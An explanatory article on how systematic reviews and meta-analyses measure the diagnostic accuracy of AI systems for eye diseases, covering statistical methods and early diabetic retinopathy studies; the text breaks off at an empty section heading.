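# How Systematic Reviews Assess the Diagnostic Accuracy of AI in Eye Disease

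## How diagnostic accuracy is measured and how reviews combine it

Diagnostic accuracy is how well a test distinguishes people who have a disease from people who do not. Since 2016, researchers have published hundreds of studies on the accuracy of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read images of the eye, and many report accuracy close to that of specialists. In a systematic review, researchers collect such studies using a method fixed in advance and judge how trustworthy each one is. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers also combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis.

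Most of this work concerns four diseases. In diabetic retinopathy, years of high blood sugar damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) kills cells in the macula, the central part of the retina. In its exudative or "wet" form, abnormal blood vessels grow there, and central vision can fail quickly without treatment. Glaucoma destroys fibres of the optic nerve, often when pressure in the eye is raised, and usually reduces side vision first. In keratoconus, the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, thins and bulges into a cone. Systems that look for retinal or optic nerve disease mostly read fundus photographs, which are colour photographs of the back of the eye, or optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Systems for keratoconus read maps of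 the cornea's curvature and thickness.

### The 2x2 table and predictive values

An accuracy study compares the results of an index test with a reference standard in the same people. The index test is the test under evaluation, here an AI system. The reference standard is the diagnosis that the researchers take as correct, which in eye studies is usually the grade given by one or more human experts. The comparison produces a 2x2 table with counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

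Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, TP/(TP + FN). Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, TN/(TN + FP), and the false positive rate is 100% minus specificity. A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. That probability is the positive predictive value, TP/(TP + FP), which neither sensitivity nor specificity gives. The negative predictive value, TN/(TN + FN), is the probability that a patient with a negative result does not have the disease.

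Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has different predictive values in a group of 10,000 people where 30% have the disease than in a group of the same size where 3% do.

| | 30% prevalence | 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 3,000 | 300 |
| True positives | 2,700 | 270 |
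| False negatives | 300 | 30 |
| People without the disease | 7,000 | 9,700 |
| False positives | 700 | 970 |
| True negatives | 6,300 | 8,730 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 22% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 99.7% |

The test is the same in both columns. In the right-hand one, nearly four out of five positive results are false alarms, simply because there are so many more healthy people to raise them. With π for the prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

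$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The gap between the columns is realistic. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health evidence, published one on AI for wet AMD in 2024. In the largest group of studies behind Cochrane's *Is artificial intelligence (AI) better than humans for diagnosing the eye condition*, the median share of images with the disease was 30%. To explain the results to the public, the reviewers imagined a population in which 1% had it. A predictive value taken from one of those studies would badly mislead a clinic screening such a population. Derezea, Ades and colleagues (2024) therefore advise reviewers to pool sensitivity and specificity, then calculate predictive values for the relevant prevalence, in *Evidence Synthesis of Diagnostic Test Accuracy for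 Decision Making*, a technical guide written for the British health evaluation body NICE.

The advice helps only to the extent that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across settings, and often they do not. Takwoingi, Riley and Deeks (2015), in *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health*, stress that both vary with the population, the setting and the skill of the people who run the test. Where prevalence is high, patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Diseased and healthy people are easiest to tell apart in a two-gate study, in which researchers recruit known patients and healthy people separately and so leave out the doubtful cases common in an ordinary clinic.

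These calculations also assume that the reference standard is free of error, but human graders make mistakes, and the effect can be large. Suppose an AI system makes no mistakes, while the graders it is compared with have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. At 30% prevalence, only 79% of the people the graders call diseased have the disease. The system flags only that 79%, so researchers would report its sensitivity as 79%. At 3% prevalence, they would report 22%. A system trained on the same graders' verdicts may instead learn their mistakes, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

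### Thresholds, the ROC curve and the AUC

Most AI systems output a score, for example between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also produces more false positives. Human readers have unstated thresholds too, since some are more willing than others to diagnose disease from a faint lesion.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The better the test, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner, where sensitivity is 100% and there are no false positives. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a test that separates diseased from healthy eyes perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than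 a randomly chosen healthy one.

So the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But a clinic works at one threshold, and Takwoingi and colleagues consider the AUC unhelpful in practice because it doesn't give separate error rates for people with and without the disease. Suppose the scores of healthy eyes follow a bell curve, and those of diseased eyes follow an identical curve 2.56 standard deviations higher. A threshold halfway between them gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the AUC is about 0.965. At a second clinic, the camera produces slightly different images that raise every score by half a standard deviation. The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed, but at the old threshold sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 78%. Among 10,000 people, 3% of whom have the disease, false alarms increase from 970 to about 2,100.

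Some researchers try every threshold on the test images and publish the sensitivity and specificity at the one that worked best. Salameh, Bossuyt and colleagues (2020), in *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, warn that choosing a threshold and measuring accuracy on the same data generally overestimates accuracy. A clinic cannot choose its threshold this way, because it has to fix the threshold before it knows who is ill.

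### Internal and external validation

Internal validation misses differences such as the second clinic's camera. In internal validation, researchers test a system on images they held back from the source of the training images. These test images usually involve the same cameras, graders and kind of patient as the training images. External validation uses images from a different source, such as another hospital or country, so it tests the system under some of the changes it will meet in use.

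Results from a development set, the images that developers used while they were still adjusting the system, are weaker evidence than either. Cochrane's reviewers found external validation for 3 of the 40 algorithms in their AMD review, while 20 had been tested only on a development set. An external test can still be easy if its images come from a public collection of textbook cases and clearly healthy eyes.

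### The steps of a review

Two documents guide reviews of diagnostic tests. Cochrane's *Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (version 2.0, 2023) covers methods, from framing the question to writing the plain-language summary. PRISMA-DTA, a 27-item checklist that the PRISMA group published in 2018, covers what reviewers should report. Reviewers can follow the checklist and still make poor decisions about methods, but it lets readers see those decisions.

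Reviewers begin with a question that specifies the participants, the index test and the target condition. They should also state the role that the test would play, because more false alarms are acceptable in a system that sorts people for referral than in one that decides on treatment. PRISMA-DTA encourages reviewers to name a minimum acceptable accuracy where they can. Salameh and colleagues cite a review of a scan for kidney stones in which the team consulted three specialists and then required an AUC and a specificity of at least 0.95. The team set no minimum for sensitivity because patients whom the scan missed would still get the usual treatment.

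The reviewers then write a protocol and register it publicly before they start the review. It lists which studies they will include and which analyses they will run, so readers can later compare it with the finished review to see whether anything changed after the results were known.

The search should cover several databases, and the reviewers should publish their search terms in full so that others can repeat it. For the AMD review, Cochrane's team searched three bibliographic databases, three clinical trial registries and a data archive, without limits on language or date. Two reviewers then independently screen the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts of the remaining studies, and settle disagreements by discussion or through a third person. A flow diagram shows the studies excluded at each stage. The entry criteria matter because admitting some designs, such as two-gate studies,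 can bias estimates of accuracy.

Reviewers extract a 2x2 table from each study, but many AI papers do not print one. Reviewers can rebuild the table if a paper gives the sensitivity, the specificity and the numbers of people with and without the disease, but not from an AUC alone. For example, with 200 diseased and 800 healthy people, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88% give 182 true positives, 18 false negatives, 704 true negatives and 96 false positives. Missing data is also a problem outside eye disease. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of systems that analyse children's breathing, the reviewers could not reconstruct the counts for many of the tests because too few figures were reported.

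Extraction involves more judgement than the word suggests:

- **Several results in one paper.** Cochrane's team took one set of figures per study, from the last stage of development or from the algorithm that the study's own authors named as optimal. The rule is clear and repeatable, though it probably favours high figures.
- **Several diseases in one system.** Where an algorithm sorted images into many classes, the same team merged everything other than wet AMD into a single "negative" class.
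- **Eyes, images or people.** The AMD studies held more than 62,000 images from about 16,000 people. Two images of one person resemble each other, so a calculation that treats them as independent yields an interval that is too narrow.
- **Ungradable images.** Say 1,000 people have the disease, 100 of them have images too poor to read, and the system flags 810 of the other 900. Leave out the poor images and sensitivity is 90%. Count them as missed and it is 81%. Refer all of those patients to a specialist, as a cautious screening programme would, and it is 91%, at the price of more needless referrals among the healthy.

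The reviewers then judge each study's risk of bias. QUADAS-2, the standard tool since 2011, has four domains: how the researchers selected patients, how they ran the index test, how sound the reference standard was, and flow and timing, which covers whether all patients received both tests and how far apart the tests were. In the first three domains, the reviewers also judge whether the study fits the review's question. A revision, *Quadas-3* (2026), replaces flow and timing with a domain on analysis.

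### Why reviewers pool sensitivity and specificity together

Averaging studies' sensitivities and specificities separately can understate accuracy when the studies use different thresholds. For example, three studies with the same number of patients could evaluate equally good systems, whose results lie on the same ROC curve, at different thresholds. The first study has a low threshold, with 99% sensitivity and 45% specificity; the second has 90% for both; and the third has a high threshold, with 45% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The average sensitivity and the average specificity are both 78%, a result that falls below the ROC curve all three systems share.

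Plain averages of the three studies give 78% sensitivity and 78% specificity. These make the systems look much worse than they are, because on the curve that all three studies share, a specificity of 78% goes with a sensitivity of about 96%. Many meta-analyses instead weight each study by its statistical precision. A proportion near 100% has a small standard error, so the most extreme figures get the most weight, and both averages rise to about 96%. This overstates the systems' accuracy, since sensitivity on the curve is only about 76% at a specificity of 96%. None of these systems could operate at either pair of averages.

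Reitsma, Glas and colleagues, in *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures in diagnostic reviews*, proposed in 2005 to keep the two measures together as a pair. The bivariate model in the form that methodologists now recommend, a later refinement of that proposal, has two levels. Within study *i*, with $n_{1i}$ diseased and $n_{0i}$ healthy people, the counts are binomial, like the number of heads in a run of coin tosses:

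$$TP_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{1i},\, Se_i), \qquad TN_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{0i},\, Sp_i)$$

Here $Se_i$ and $Sp_i$ are the true sensitivity and specificity in that study, which its observed figures estimate with some error. Between studies the true values themselves differ. The model describes them on the logit scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This transformation stretches proportions that lie between 0 and 1 over the whole number line: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The pairs of logits follow a joint normal distribution:

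$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{logit}(Se_i)\\ \text{logit}(Sp_i)\end{pmatrix} \sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}\mu_1\\ \mu_2\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_1^2 & \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2\\ \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 & \sigma_2^2\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

Converting $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ back into percentages gives the summary sensitivity and specificity. The standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the true values vary from study to study. The correlation ρ describes the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. It is usually negative because studies with lower thresholds have higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

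The binomial level matters most for small studies. If a system detects the disease in all 40 patients who have it, the observed sensitivity is 100% and its logit is infinite. Older methods, including the 2005 version of the model, treated the observed logits as normally distributed and needed an artificial correction to the counts in such cases. The binomial model can use the counts without correction. Having few studies is a harder problem than having small ones, because a review of three studies has six observed proportions from which to estimate five parameters.

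How much is lost by ignoring the correlation is debatable. *Meta-analysis of studies of diagnostic accuracy*, a set of conference slides, notes that separate meta-analyses of the two measures can give a good summary point if they use logits. In the three imaginary studies, the average logits convert back to 90% and 90%, which is a point on the curve. However, separate analyses cannot show the joint uncertainty. Two independent ranges, each from 45% to 99%, would allow for a study with 99% on both measures or 45% on both, although nothing in the data resembles either. A joint model is needed to draw the right region around the summary point and to test formally whether one system is more accurate than another.

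### The summary ROC curve

When studies use different thresholds, a curve may summarize their results better than a point. In 2001 the statisticians Rutter and Gatsonis published the hierarchical summary ROC (HSROC) model, which assumes that each study has its own ROC curve. One parameter describes how accurate the test is in that study, and another describes where the study's threshold falls on the curve. Because each study contributes only one point, which is too little to determine the shape of its curve, the model uses the same shape parameter for all studies.

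This looks like a rival to the bivariate model but is nearly the same thing. Harbord, Deeks and colleagues, in *A unification of models for meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies*, worked out how the two relate, and as long as the analysis includes no further study characteristics, they are mathematically equivalent. Reviewers can fit the bivariate model and calculate the curve from its parameters. The formulas that Derezea and colleagues give for this reduce to a straight line on the logit scale:

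$$\text{logit}(Se) = \mu_1 - \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\,\bigl(\text{logit}(Sp) - \mu_2\bigr)$$

The line runs through the summary point, and its slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations. For the three imaginary studies, that ratio is 1 and ρ is −1, so the line passes through all three. With real studies, ρ is closer to 0 and the points scatter around the line, because the studies differ in more than their thresholds. Other curves are compatible with the same model, but reviewers mostly use this one, which treats sensitivity and specificity alike.

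Takwoingi and colleagues compare a summary point with a summary curve, using studies of a screening questionnaire for bipolar disorder. Of 30 studies, 19 used the recommended threshold of 7 points, and the bivariate model gave a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 79% for these. The curve could include all 30 studies and had a sensitivity of 70% at a specificity of 77%. The summary point leaves out 11 studies but applies to a known threshold, whereas the curve does not show which questionnaire score gives its result. They consider a summary point from mixed thresholds to have no clinical interpretation.

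That conclusion poses a problem for reviews of AI. A score of 0.5 from one algorithm has no fixed relation to 0.5 from another, unlike a score of 7 on a questionnaire, which is the same everywhere. Cochrane's team pooled dozens of different algorithms for AMD into summary points and stated that they assumed a common threshold across studies. This assumption is defensible if every developer aimed for the same clinical cut-off, but it is hard to check from published tables. It is easier to defend in reviews of a single commercial system at its factory setting.

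### Heterogeneity and certainty

Heterogeneity means differences between studies' results beyond what chance would produce. The most familiar measure is I², the percentage of the variation between results that is due to real differences rather than chance. Takwoingi and colleagues advise against using I² for test accuracy because it is calculated separately for sensitivity and specificity and doesn't account for the threshold. I² also approaches 100% when the studies are very large, because chance then accounts for little of the variation.

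A prediction interval is more useful to someone about to install a system: it gives the range in which the true accuracy in a new, similar setting is likely to fall. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of treatments, calculate it as

$$M \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE(M)^2}$$

where *M* is the pooled mean, *SE(M)* its standard error, τ the standard deviation between studies, *k* the number of studies and $t_{k-1}$ a multiplier close to 2 unless studies are few. The familiar confidence interval leaves out τ². It expresses uncertainty about the average alone, and it shrinks as studies accumulate, however much they disagree.

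The prediction interval for sensitivity in a new study can be much wider than the confidence interval for average sensitivity. For example, if 30 very large studies have a summary sensitivity of 90% and a between-study standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, the 95% confidence interval is 86% to 93%, but the 95% prediction interval is 53% to 99%. At a new hospital, the system could therefore detect nearly all patients with the disease or miss nearly half of them. The bivariate model gives a prediction region instead, an area on the ROC plot that accounts for sensitivity, specificity and the correlation between them. Both the interval and the region become unreliable when there are few studies.

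The last step is to grade how certain the pooled estimate is. Most teams that do this use GRADE, which has four levels, from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, participants or settings that do not match the question, unexplained heterogeneity, wide confidence intervals and suspected publication bias. Publication bias is the tendency for good results to be published more often than bad ones, and statistical tests have little power to detect it in accuracy studies. An estimate with a narrow confidence interval can still receive a low rating. For the 28 AMD algorithms without external validation, Cochrane's reviewers obtained a pooled sensitivity of 93%, with a confidence interval of 89% to 96%, but rated the evidence as low certainty.

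## The first deep learning studies of diabetic retinopathy, 2016 to 2018

Computers were grading retinal photographs in routine care well before deep learning. Scotland began a national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy in 2003, with a network of cameras and supporting software. The software helps with grading, stores the images and can generate referrals to eye clinics (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*). For over a decade the programme used rule-based grading software, which searches for features that people have specified beforehand. Microaneurysms, an early sign of the disease, are tiny bulges in blood vessels that appear in photographs as red dots. Programmers can write code that searches for these dots by size, shape and contrast. Human graders can then concentrate on the images in which the software finds something.

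Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, ran software of this kind, called iGrading, on 8,271 consecutive screening episodes in South London. One version looked for microaneurysms alone, and another also looked for blot haemorrhages (larger spots of blood) and exudates (yellow deposits that leak from damaged vessels). The team tested each version with one photograph per eye and with two, giving four sets of results. The use of consecutive patients is a strength, but the reference standard is weaker because the team sent a case to arbitration only when the software and the original human grade disagreed. Arbitration could therefore turn an apparent software error into a correct answer, but it could not detect cases where the software and the human grader were both wrong.

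Deep learning systems learn to grade images from examples, without a programmed description of lesions such as haemorrhages. They use a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable parameters. During training, the network produces a grade for each of a large number of images, and the training procedure compares it with the human grade and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the network can grade new photographs.

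In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) report much higher specificity than two older systems they cite, all tested on Messidor-2, a public collection of French images. One older system had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 59.4%, and the other had 93.8% and 72.2%. The new network had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9%. The reference standards differed, so the comparison is rough, but differences in grading are unlikely to explain a specificity gap of more than 20 points.

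### Google's study of 2016

Gulshan and most of the co-authors worked at Google. They trained their network on 128,175 images from three Indian eye hospitals and from EyePACS, an American screening network. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each image three to seven times. The final system averaged the outputs of ten networks trained on the same data. When the team repeated the training with smaller samples, performance levelled off at around 60,000 images.

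They tested the system on two sets of images. EyePACS-1 was a random sample of 9,963 photographs from 4,997 patients, taken at EyePACS sites in 2015. It did not overlap with the training images but came from the same network, so this test was closer to internal than external validation. Messidor-2, with 1,748 photographs from 874 patients at three French hospitals, provided an external test. The system was meant to detect referable diabetic retinopathy, defined as moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema (swelling of the central retina), or both. Since swelling is hard to see in a flat photograph, graders used exudates near the centre of the macula as a sign of it.

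The AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2. The team chose two thresholds in advance using only development images, which avoided inflating the results by picking the best threshold on the test set. They set one for high specificity, to match the ophthalmologists, and the other for high sensitivity, to suit a screening programme.

A reviewer can read the 2x2 table for the high-specificity threshold from the paper's flow diagram. EyePACS-1 has 617 true positives, 66 false negatives, 150 false positives and 7,955 true negatives, which give the reported sensitivity of 90.3% and specificity of 98.1%. The reviewer has to reconstruct the counts for the screening threshold from the percentages. At that threshold, false negatives fall from 66 to about 17, but false positives rise from 150 to about 535. A review that takes one result per study must choose between the two thresholds, and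 there is no clear reason in the paper to prefer either.

Small errors add to reviewers' work. The abstract gives the number of gradable EyePACS-1 images as 8,878, but the text and flow diagram give 8,788. For Messidor-2, the reported sensitivity is 87.0%, but the printed counts give 86.6%, a difference of one image.

In their main analysis, Gulshan and colleagues excluded 1,158 EyePACS-1 photographs that the ophthalmologists considered ungradable, nearly 12% of the set. When they counted ungradable images as referable in a second analysis, specificity at the screening threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, while sensitivity hardly changed. The lower specificity is a better guide to a clinic's workload, but a reviewer who extracts only the main result will miss it. Messidor-2 had only three ungradable images, too few to show the effect.

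The reference standard was the majority vote of eight ophthalmologists for EyePACS-1 and seven for Messidor-2, with ties counted as referable. On the EyePACS-1 images that the majority called referable, average agreement was 78%, and all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only a fifth of the images. The paper plots the algorithm's results alongside those of the individual ophthalmologists, which favours the ophthalmologists because each one's vote had helped to decide the right answer. The algorithm also had an advantage, because experts who set the standard had helped to develop it. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a test against other graders.

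With about two photographs per patient, the confidence intervals are also somewhat too narrow.

### Singapore's screening programme

A team in Singapore published a much larger evaluation in 2017. They trained a network on 76,370 images taken from 2010 to 2013 in the national screening programme for people with diabetes, and tested it on 71,896 images of 14,880 patients screened by the same programme in 2014 and 2015. They also tested it on ten other datasets, with a total of 40,752 images, from Singapore, China, Hong Kong, Australia, Mexico and the United States.

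The team used the training data to set a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 90%. In the main test, which counted each eye separately, the system had a sensitivity of 90.5%, a specificity of 91.6% and an AUC of 0.936. The programme's trained graders, who are not doctors, had a similar sensitivity (91.2%) but a specificity of 99.3%, so the system referred about 8% of healthy eyes and the graders fewer than 1%. The researchers therefore simulated a two-step process in which graders check the images the system flags. For referable disease of any kind, including two other eye conditions that the system looked for, this process had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 99.5%.

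Of the 14,880 patients, 6,291 had also attended in the years that supplied the training images. This would be a serious flaw if the network had learned to recognise individual eyes, but the team repeated the analysis on the other 8,589 patients and found similar accuracy. The definition of disease is a bigger problem for a reviewer. The study counted ungradable eyes as referable from the start, and according to its figures they made up 404 of the 1,053 referable eyes, more than a third. Google's main analysis excluded ungradable images, so the two sensitivities measure different things even though both papers call the target referable diabetic retinopathy.

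With the threshold fixed, specificity varied more than sensitivity across the ten other datasets. Sensitivity ranged from 91.8% to 100%, above the team's 90% target, while specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%. In the Singapore Indian Eye Study, one of the ten, the AUC of 0.917 was only slightly below that of the main test, but the system flagged 27% of healthy eyes, compared with 8% in the main test. Part of the variation may come from the reference standards, since retinal specialists graded some datasets and general ophthalmologists, optometrists or trained graders did the others. In the main test, a single retinal specialist set the standard.

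Two careful reviewers could extract different numbers from the same row of this paper's results. Alongside the percentages, the paper prints counts of images on which the system and the graders agreed or disagreed, which look like 2x2 tables. In five of the ten datasets, the specificity calculated from these counts is 4 to 10 percentage points lower than the one reported. For the Singapore Indian Eye Study, it is 63% rather than 73%. The counts and the percentages may be based on different units of analysis or different graders.

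The same paper also reported the system's accuracy in detecting possible glaucoma and AMD in people with diabetes. Only 0.1% of the test images showed possible glaucoma, so the confidence interval for the sensitivity of 96.4% is wide, from 82% to almost 100%. The team later used the system instead of human graders to estimate how common retinopathy was among 18,912 patients in several countries.

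### The American trial that led to authorisation

Both of these studies applied algorithms to existing photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) instead recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States between January and July 2017. As in the older approach, the system, IDx-DR, has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. Most of them are neural networks, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one decision. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography operated it after four hours of training.

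The reference standard was more demanding than in the earlier studies. Certified photographers took OCT scans and wide-field stereoscopic photographs, which let readers see swelling and covered more than twice the retinal area of the AI system's images. Three readers at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the system's result. Each patient was classified by the worse eye, and the target condition was "more than mild" retinopathy or macular oedema.

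The system detected 173 of 198 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from statistical models, and the model for specificity corrects for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, recruitment began to target patients with poorly controlled blood sugar because too few participants had retinopathy. These patients supplied 101 of the 198 cases. About 24% of all the patients analysed had disease, compared with 19% of those recruited in the ordinary way. A reviewer who builds a 2x2 table from the patient counts will get the uncorrected specificity of 89.5%.

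According to the trial's abstract, the system exceeded all its superiority endpoints, including 85% for sensitivity. However, only the point estimate for sensitivity exceeded 85%, and its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The null hypothesis was a sensitivity below 75%. For specificity, the whole confidence interval, which starts at 88.3%, was above the endpoint of 82.5%.

The main result leaves out 73 of the 892 patients who completed the procedures. Among these 73, 48% had a lens that was clouded or could not be graded, compared with 10% of the patients analysed. The reading centre had no complete grade for 40 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the system had been wrong about all 40. The system rejected the images of the other 33, of whom 10 had disease. Counting those 10 as missed cases and the remaining 23 as correct negatives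 would lower sensitivity to 83%. If the clinic referred all 33 instead, sensitivity would be 88% and specificity 86%.

| | EyePACS-1 | Messidor-2 | Singapore, main test | US trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Image | Image | Eye | Patient |
| Number analysed | 8,788 | 1,745 | 35,948 | 819 |
| Share with target condition | 7.8% | 14.6% | 3.0% | 24% |
| Ungradable images | Left out | Left out | Counted as disease | Left out |
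| Reference standard | 8 ophthalmologists | 7 ophthalmologists | 1 retinal specialist | Reading centre |
| Sensitivity | 90.3% or 97.5% | 87.0% or 96.1% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 98.1% or 93.4% | 98.5% or 93.9% | 91.6% | 90.7% |

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had shown a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the ten-point drop and attribute it to the stricter reference standard, to images taken by novices, and to recruiting patients as they came. If they are right, part of the drop reflects errors that the laboratory test could not detect. The OCT scans support this. They showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients, and the reading centre had identified only 6 of them from its photographs. The AI system flagged 16 of the 19. Studies that rely on photographs for their reference standard, as Google's and Singapore's did,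 cannot detect such cases.

The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was affiliated with the company. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the data were final. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and its manufacturer reports use in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Developers ran all three of these early evaluations on their own systems, and independent comparisons of marketed products came later.

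### Early use in clinics

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports another test by a system's developers, this time in an ordinary practice with four doctors in Midland, Western Australia. Over six months, two nurses photographed 193 patients with diabetes, and an ophthalmologist read every image as the reference standard. The system's positive predictive value of 12% looks like failure, because only two of the 17 patients it flagged needed referral.

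The system's specificity, or accuracy among healthy people, was 92% in Midland, close to the 93% in the developers' earlier test on stored images. But prevalence was only about 1% in Midland, compared with roughly one in three in the image databases. Six of the false alarms came from drusen, yellowish deposits associated with AMD that resemble exudates. Others came from a dirty lens, uneven exposure and reflections from the retina. Kanagasingam and colleagues concluded that an ophthalmologist should look at flagged images before anyone is referred.

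The study provides almost no information about sensitivity because only two patients needed referral. The system caught both, which a meta-analysis would record as 100% sensitivity. The paper says that no confidence interval can be generated, but the exact binomial method gives one from 16% to 100%.

Google first deployed its system in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist elsewhere to read their photographs, while the system could in principle give the result in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used it. They describe a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with few resources could supply.

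Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Its designers had made it reject poor photographs to protect accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the eye was healthy. Slow internet connections caused more delay, since the system processed images remotely. One nurse reported that only ten patients got through in the first two hours of a morning.

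No pooled estimate of accuracy includes this finding. Beede and colleagues studied how people worked with the system, so their paper has no 2x2 table, and a review of diagnostic accuracy would exclude it at screening. An ordinary accuracy study would probably report the rejected images only as a number in the flow diagram, if at all.

The system itself was accurate in Thailand. It had received European approval in 2018 under the name ARDA, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a prospective test on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists, who read the same images as a safety check, had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same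 specificity. The sites referred 31.5% of the patients for signs of diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or low visual acuity.

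## The 2019 review comparing deep learning with clinicians

Google and the Singapore team each compared their algorithm's results with those of human graders, and researchers studying other diseases, such as skin and breast cancer, were making similar comparisons. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed such studies for any disease that clinicians diagnose from medical images. Alastair Denniston, a consultant ophthalmologist in Birmingham, led the team, which included researchers from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The review had no funding.

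The team registered a protocol and searched four databases for studies published between January 2012 and early June 2019. They included studies in which a deep learning system classified images by disease, and excluded those in which it only outlined a structure or read waveforms instead of images.

### From 31,587 records to 14 studies

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records found | 31,587 |
| Articles left to review | more than 20,500 |
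| Studies that met the entry criteria | 82, with 147 patient cohorts |
| Studies with enough data for a 2x2 table | 69 |
| Studies with external validation | 25 |
| Studies with external validation that tested AI and clinicians on the same sample | 14 |

Denniston told the press that independent reviewers had high confidence in the claims of fewer than 1% of the 20,500 articles. David Curtis, a geneticist at University College London, wrote that since only 14 of over 20,000 studies were good enough to use, almost all published studies of AI for medical imaging "can be safely ignored". His comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI*, a collection of comments for journalists.

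A database search also catches papers on other questions, and most of the 20,500 papers were excluded for not meeting the entry criteria, which does not mean they were badly done. The 1% figure is therefore not a measure of research quality. The American trial of IDx-DR, for example, would not have met the stated criteria, however rigorous it was, because it did not compare the system with a group of clinicians. The 82 eligible studies are a better denominator. Only 30% of them had external validation, and only 17% also tested AI and clinicians on the same external sample. Thirteen did not give enough data for a 2x2 table.

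The 25 externally validated studies covered 13 specialties, and only breast cancer and skin cancer had more than three studies each, according to *Lancet: Many AI studies lack quality and depth*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. Eye disease therefore accounted for at most three of the 25, and at most three of the final 14. Anyone who wants pooled accuracy for a particular eye disease needs a larger review, such as *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* (Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2021), which included 82 eye studies in its meta-analysis.

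In the 69 studies with usable tables, the sensitivity of deep learning ranged from 9.7% to 100%, with a mean of 79.1% and a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Specificity ranged from 38.9% to 100%, with a mean of 88.3% and a standard deviation of about 10 points. Because these averages combine different diseases, thresholds and kinds of validation, a hospital can learn very little from them about any system it might buy.

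### AI and clinicians on the same sample

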